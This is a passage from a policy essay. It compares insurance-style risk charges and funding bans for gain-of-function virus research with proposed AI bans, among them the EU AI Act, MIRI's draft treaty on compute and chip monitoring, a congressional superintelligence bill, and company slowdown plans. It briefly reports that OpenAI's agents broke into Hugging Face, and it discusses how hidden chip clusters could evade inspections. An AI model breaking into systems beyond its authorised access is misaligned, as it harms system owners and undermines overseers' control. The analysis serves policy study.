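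Under the proposal, risk experts would estimate only the risk and convert it into a dollar amount. The funder would add that amount to the cost of the grant, and scientists would judge as usual whether the project was worth the total. A $2 million experiment with a $3 million risk charge would have to compete with other research costing $5 million. A safer experiment on the same question would carry a smaller charge.

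Compulsory insurance could put a price on the risk of this research. A new law would make laboratories strictly liable for accidents, and insurers would set the premiums. Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and collect a charge.

The table converts both risk estimates into yearly prices for one laboratory. It values each life at $10 million, as in the earlier extinction example, and uses Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls for both estimates. It also treats any spread beyond the first victim as a pandemic, which overstates Fouchier's risk. The last row gives the expected claims on a policy that pays at most $10 billion, excluding the insurer's expenses and cost of capital.

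| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 to 1.6 million | 0.00005 to 0.05 |
| Price of the full risk | $20bn to $16,000bn | $500 to $480,000 |
| Premium with a $10bn limit | $1m to $10m | 2.5 cents to 30 cents |

Charging the full price based on Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate would close every laboratory that does this research, while a charge of $500 would barely affect a laboratory's budget. Even if lives were valued much lower, at $100,000 each, the lowest price from their estimate would be $200 million a year, which would still close the laboratories.

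A funder may be able to decide whether to support an experiment without knowing its exact chance of causing a pandemic. Suppose the experiment is worth $10 million a year more than the safer research it would replace. A pandemic that killed 20 million people would cost $200 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million, so the experiment is worth doing only if its yearly chance of causing one is below 1 in 20 million. For that to be true, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the chance would have to be more than 2,000 times too high.

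The experiments could be worth far more than $10 million if they helped to prevent pandemics. Fouchier points out that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. Research that made them 1 percent less likely would reduce the chance of a pandemic each year by 1 in 3,000, which is within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for the risk that one laboratory adds. This is probably the best argument for the experiments, but it assumes that their warnings can help prevent pandemics, and nobody has yet used them to stop one.

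### Problems with charging laboratories

Farquhar and colleagues report that no functioning market for this insurance exists. A pandemic could cost more than the largest reinsurers own. So few laboratories need insuring that modelling the risk might also cost more than an insurer would earn. They suggest limiting the industry's total liability and leaving the worst outcomes to regulators. But a $10 billion policy would cover only 0.005 percent of the harm from a pandemic that killed 20 million people, valued as in the table.

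Competition between insurers might make the premium less accurate, because an insurer that accepted Fouchier's low estimate of the risk would sell the policy for almost nothing. Farquhar and colleagues expect insurers to guard against underpricing, but an insurer could underprice the policy for decades without facing a claim.

Victims would also have to show which laboratory the virus came from. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at Pirbright, an English research site. The source was known, but prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and consumers bore the cost. Strict liability would have removed the need to prove negligence, but it would not help with COVID-19, because people still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals.

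Tracing the harm is even harder if a terrorist uses a published paper to make the virus. Gryphon Scientific concluded that the risk of deliberate misuse looked at least as large as the risk of accidents, so insurance against accidents could leave out half the risk or more. A charge set by a central body could account for misuse, because nobody would have to prove a case in court. But scientists could put political pressure on that body, and unlike an insurer, it would not lose money by charging too little.

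Laboratories, like AI developers, might hide accidents that would raise their premiums, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers from raising premiums when accidents are reported. This would remove a reason to hide accidents, but a laboratory with a bad record would then pay no more than a careful one. Inspections could make up for some of the accident information that insurers could no longer use to set premiums.

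It is also unclear whether public funders would respond to the price. A university would pay its premium out of a grant, rather than out of profits as a company does. Farquhar and colleagues suggest increasing research budgets to make up for the charges. That would preserve the incentive to avoid dangerous work if a funder received a fixed sum and could spend it on safer projects instead. If the government reimbursed each charge, the incentive would disappear.

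### The American funding bans

The first restriction was voluntary. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both H5N1 teams, agreed to a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They later extended the pause and ended it after a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for a wider range of experiments and asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of risky proposals, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) called for the government to publish these reviews in advance and for senior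 officials to sign off on approvals.

The executive order of May 2025 stopped funding for this research again, and the policy of July 2026 made the ban permanent. In its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH, the main American funder of medical research, calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of this work.

| | Research covered | Consequence |
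|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious through the air | No new federal funding |
| 2017 framework | Work that creates an enhanced pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death | Federal funding possible after review |
| 2026 policy | Seven kinds of change to any biological agent, if the result could seriously harm society | No federal funding |

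The seven changes include making an agent more harmful, more contagious or resistant to treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Wain-Hobson (2026), who supports the ban, says in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and the re-creation of the 1918 flu virus.

Scientists must first decide whether their work falls under the ban. An independent body then reviews uncertain cases and may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared safe. If funded research unexpectedly turns out to fall under the ban, the scientists must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

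The penalties give universities a strong reason to obey. A university that receives $500 million a year in federal life sciences funding could lose $2.5 billion over five years. If a forbidden experiment were worth $1 million to the university, even a 0.05 percent chance of detection should deter it. But the university would also have good reason to avoid lawful research that an official might later classify as forbidden.

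### Disputes over the definition

The United States Government prohibits experiments with "a substantial risk" of one of the seven changes and requires review if the likelihood is only "non-trivial", but it doesn't give a number for either. It also tells officials to weigh the possible medical benefits against the harm, so two reviewers could disagree about whether an experiment is banned.

Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Lipsitch, who has long supported stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Wain-Hobson approves of reviewing uncertain cases individually, because no list could cover everything biologists might do.

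The earlier definitions had the opposite weakness, since a list of three viruses is easy to apply but leaves out every other virus that could cause a pandemic. A risk charge would avoid some of these disputes, because a slightly dangerous project could pay a little and continue. Assessors would still have to estimate the risk, and the two estimates for H5N1 show how widely experts can disagree.

### What the bans stopped and what they miss

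When Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote in 2014, the pause had affected 18 of more than 250 NIH projects on flu and coronaviruses. Some of those 18 may not have belonged under it, and scientists were negotiating with NIH to resume them. In 2025 the government suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so the order probably removed less pandemic risk than the number of suspended projects suggests. Huxiu reports that the projects are still suspended. The suspension continues until agencies issue detailed guidance, due by mid-November 2026, and set up the new review system.

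Nobody can tell from the record whether the first pause prevented a disaster. If each of the 18 projects had carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate for one laboratory, stopping them all for three years would have removed a 0.5 to 5 percent chance of a pandemic. That would be a very large benefit, but even at the high end, there would probably have been no laboratory pandemic in those three years without the pause.

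American funding bans can stop work in other countries. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that both H5N1 studies, including the Dutch one, received money through the same NIH award. But Fouchier also disclosed funding from the European Union, so a European laboratory may be able to continue without American money. The 2026 policy prohibits federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, and allows it elsewhere abroad only if oversight is adequate. This keeps American money out of poorly supervised laboratories, but it also gives the United States one less way to influence them.

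It is unclear how much research has moved abroad because of the bans. Lipsitch and Inglesby warned in 2014 that countries usually learn about such experiments elsewhere only when a journal publishes them, and that the prestige of the work could attract less experienced laboratories. Farquhar and colleagues expect many researchers to stay at leading laboratories even if they have to pay a charge. They suggest that top journals could require proof of insurance from authors in every country. But journals have shown little willingness to act as gatekeepers. In a 2012 survey of 127 life sciences journals, none reported ever refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds.

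Privately funded research is the larger gap within the United States. Universities that receive federal money must identify and monitor privately funded experiments of the forbidden kind and report them each year. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar controls, though refusing may count against it if it later applies for federal money. The United States Government acknowledges that stopping all such work would require a new law.

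An insurance requirement would also need a new law, but it could apply to every laboratory in the country, whoever paid for the work. If the law required a large amount of coverage and insurers found Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate more convincing than Fouchier's, they would probably refuse to insure experiments like those on H5N1, and the requirement would effectively ban such experiments in private laboratories too.

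## AI bans in force and the proposal to prohibit superintelligence

The American ban on funding gain-of-function research tries to stop scientists from making a dangerous virus at all. Most AI bans now in force instead forbid particular uses of AI and let developers build models as capable as they like. The newer proposals would forbid anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people.

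### Banned uses in the European Union

The EU AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. Nobody may sell or use a system in the EU that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions or exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. The Act also forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime from their profile alone, copying photographs in bulk from the internet to build face-recognition databases, and using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or politics. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes, such as finding a missing person.

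A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter 2026 level for a year, its maximum fine would be about $4.7 billion. For small companies and start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with €2 million of annual revenue could be fined at most €140,000. This protects small firms from ruin, but it also makes the fine a weaker deterrent for the companies that have the least to lose.

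In July 2026 the EU added prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. According to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the ban applies to systems made for this purpose, such as "nudifier" apps. It also applies to a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures.

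The rule for general image generators is more like a negligence standard than a ban, because a provider that takes reasonable care can keep selling its system. An inspector can test compliance by entering prompts and checking the images. This approach would work poorly for superintelligence, because the danger might begin before anyone had a finished system to test.

The AI Act places duties on developers of very capable models. Those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must normally assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, but they do not have to stop training.

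### The statement of October 2025

The statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence dates from October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed it within months. Developers would not be allowed to start until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the organisers' own polling found that 64 percent of people agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo.

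The statement is one sentence long and does not specify who would decide when scientists agree. The AI experts in the 2023 survey disagreed widely about the chance of extinction. If consensus requires nearly everyone in the field to think the danger is small, a pessimistic minority could keep the ban in place for decades.

The statement also gives no measurable limit. Nobody can tell before training whether the next model will be superintelligent, so a company could promise to obey the ban and keep training larger models until one was superintelligent. An enforceable ban has to stop developers at an earlier point that an inspector can recognise.

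### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and draft much of a treaty around it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would organise inspections and could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The main limits would apply to the computing used in training.

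| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and expected FLOP in advance, and uses only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

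Developers have already passed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using these models, partly because developers have released many of them publicly and cannot recall them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the computing limit low because they do not know where the danger begins.

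To enforce the limit, inspectors must know where the chips are. Frontier training requires thousands of specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100. Within 120 days, countries would have to place every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s in a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

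Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips by calculating what that many could do. Running at half their maximum speed, a realistic but optimistic assumption, they would perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore train a small model easily but would have to run the chips for about two years to break the main limit.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Few companies would need watching, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Members could normally sell chips only to other members, which would give countries a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol used limits on trade in CFCs in the same way.

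At the declared sites, running an existing model would be legal, but training a large new one would not. Inspectors might distinguish the two by measuring the chips' power use and network traffic, or by repeating some of the declared work and checking whether the results match. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If it kept trying to build superintelligence, other members could take further steps to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare these steps with past interventions against countries that violated arms control agreements. Their wording seems broad enough to include sabotage or a military strike.

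The halt could last decades. Before ending it, governments might require researchers to have spent years solving problems of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They might also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop more capable AI.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

A limit on FLOP becomes looser as researchers learn to achieve more with each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years into the agreement, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have required 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the equivalent would be 2.16 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁶ FLOP at which the Future of Life Institute's model liability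 bill would begin to cover frontier models.

The same progress would weaken the rule on chips. The table also shows how long 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would take to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

| Years after the start | Threefold a year: a 10²⁴ run matches an original run of | Time needed on 16 H100s | Sixfold a year: a 10²⁴ run matches an original run of | Time needed on 16 H100s |
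|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 81 days | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 20 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 27 days | 2.16 × 10²⁶ | 3 days |

(Faster chips would not make this worse, because the rule counts computing power in units of one H100. A chip twice as fast counts as two.)

The technical body could lower the limits to keep up. After three years of threefold annual improvement, it would have to forbid runs above about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP and monitor anyone with more than about 0.6 of an H100's computing power. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible, and think it would be wrong even if it were.

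They therefore propose restricting research as well. If the restrictions reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 20 percent, a 27-fold gain would take about 18 years instead of three. Imperfect restrictions could thus keep the computing limit useful for much longer, provided that no sudden breakthrough occurred.

But breakthroughs sometimes occur. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. An entirely new approach to AI might need so few chips that tracking them would be pointless.

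The restrictions would apply to research that makes general AI models more capable and to work that would help people evade inspections. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. If inspectors found an unfamiliar technique in a reported training run, that would suggest somebody had done forbidden research.

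Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want to leave narrow, useful systems alone but expect the restrictions to be somewhat broad within AI. A method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train may do the same for a model that finds new drugs, and banning it would block both. Governments would also gain a reason to question scientists about their private work. A new training method may also fit in a short program, which is much easier to hide or send abroad than a warehouse of chips.

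Limits on training also don't cover improvements that come from letting a finished model work for longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues accept that such methods could undermine the agreement, and warn that if somebody has already trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments will have to control who runs it, which would be more invasive. They wrote this in 2025. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which suggests that an agreement signed today might need rules for existing models too.

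### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They argue that the two countries could limit such defection because together they have enough influence over trade and chips to bring in or hold back almost everyone else.

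A member could also leave and resume training quickly, because the agreement lets it keep its chips. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a country by a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services that run on those chips. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version as a compromise.

The two leading countries may be the hardest to control. The Executive Council approves inspections of suspicious sites, called challenge inspections, and its decisions require both countries' consent, so it seems that either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft also relies on each country's satellites and spies to watch the other. These might discover a violation, but discovering violations in Syria did little to stop them.

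**Secret projects.** A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether 1,000 could be found, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At the speed assumed earlier, a hidden group of 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days but would need over three years for 10²⁶. A secret project could therefore break the rules without building anything close to the most capable models, at least until efficiency improved. Inspectors would still have an easier task than they do with biological weapons.

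The proposed ban would give governments the authority to monitor data centres and track researchers, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest that narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but if it is decades away, the monitoring would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

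Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, people could keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for safe purposes such as medicine. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would still lose valuable AI, but they think avoiding even a 10 percent chance of extinction is worth that loss.

Jones considers a case in which advanced AI would halve a death rate of 1 percent a year. A twenty-year halt would then prevent AI from saving about 10 percent of the population. That is as many people as the expected deaths, among those now alive, from a 10 percent chance of extinction. Someone who cared only about people now alive, and believed that the halt would remove the whole risk, would therefore be roughly indifferent between halting and continuing. Giving weight to later generations favours the halt, because they could still enjoy the benefits after it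 ended. But AI may never save so many lives, and the halt may not remove the whole risk.

A shorter halt would have smaller drawbacks. Some developers hope that AI systems will soon do alignment research themselves, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem and more capable ones may be unsafe to rely on. They think a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short.

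Superintelligence has no agreed definition. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test for. Their draft therefore treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors can then count FLOP instead of judging how intelligent a model is, but the rule will also forbid many harmless models.

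### The ban proposed in Congress

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft treaty's limit, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Developers could not train or modify such systems during the pause, or release any they had not already released.

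*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Even without the threat of prison, dissolution would deter a judgment-proof developer more than damages would, because its shareholders would lose the company's whole value, which for a frontier developer far exceeds its cash.

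Their definition of superintelligence is much broader than MIRI's. It includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A strict official might apply this to models that companies already sell. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities become unacceptable. Developers would want to know this beforehand because they could face decades in prison.

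Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Both versions went to committee. Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which could help the bill get a hearing. President Trump could still veto it, and his administration has ruled out even requiring companies to get a license before releasing new models.

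### Companies that want to slow down

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The voluntary agreement covers internal controls and outside auditors, and does not require anyone to stop training models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has welcomed it but argues that a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

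In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation to slow AI development. He considers stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside companies. After finishing a powerful new model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build a successor. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing this wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The law would also prevent companies from training or deploying increasingly capable models unless they met safety standards matched to the models' capabilities.

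That last rule is a conditional ban, so Amodei and Sanders disagree less than it appears from their slogans. If no developer could meet the standard, Amodei's law would stop the most capable models too. The main difference is that Amodei expects developers to meet the standard, whereas Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. In response to the essay, Casar said Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

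Under Amodei's plan, a company that followed every rule could still be liable for the harm it caused, so insurers would still have claims to price. The plan is stricter than the original version of California's Senate Bill 813, which offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits.

Anthropic has already taken some small steps. It postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new model in research on later ones, a much shorter wait than Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose about 9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not see the six-week delay as a serious loss, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

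Safety advocates have reason to examine the details of Anthropic's proposals. In October they complained that a leaked bill drafted by the company would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, starting with the ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cites the resulting competitive disadvantage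 as a reason for common standards.

OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Perplexity measures a model's ability more directly than FLOP does, so better training methods would not loosen a perplexity limit the way they would loosen a FLOP limit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. An inspector would need much less help from the developer to count chips than to check perplexity scores.

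### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments that would lead MIRI's agreement, agreed in September 2026 to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue's aims include sharing good practice for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

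Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their November meeting in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Even if both countries keep to the agreement, it restricts only how armies use AI. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

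Scher and colleagues expected governments to start with modest steps to build confidence and share information, and their plan reaches the full ban only after several stages. A warning channel fits the first stage, but nothing the two governments have announced would limit training or let inspectors into a data centre.

American policy on chips also makes a later agreement harder. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but licenses some, including Nvidia's H200. Amodei wants to block such shipments so that American developers can keep their lead and have time to be careful. MIRI's plan would instead let China buy chips freely if it joined the agreement and accepted inspections. Until it does, each chip China buys or makes adds to the number that inspectors would later have to find.
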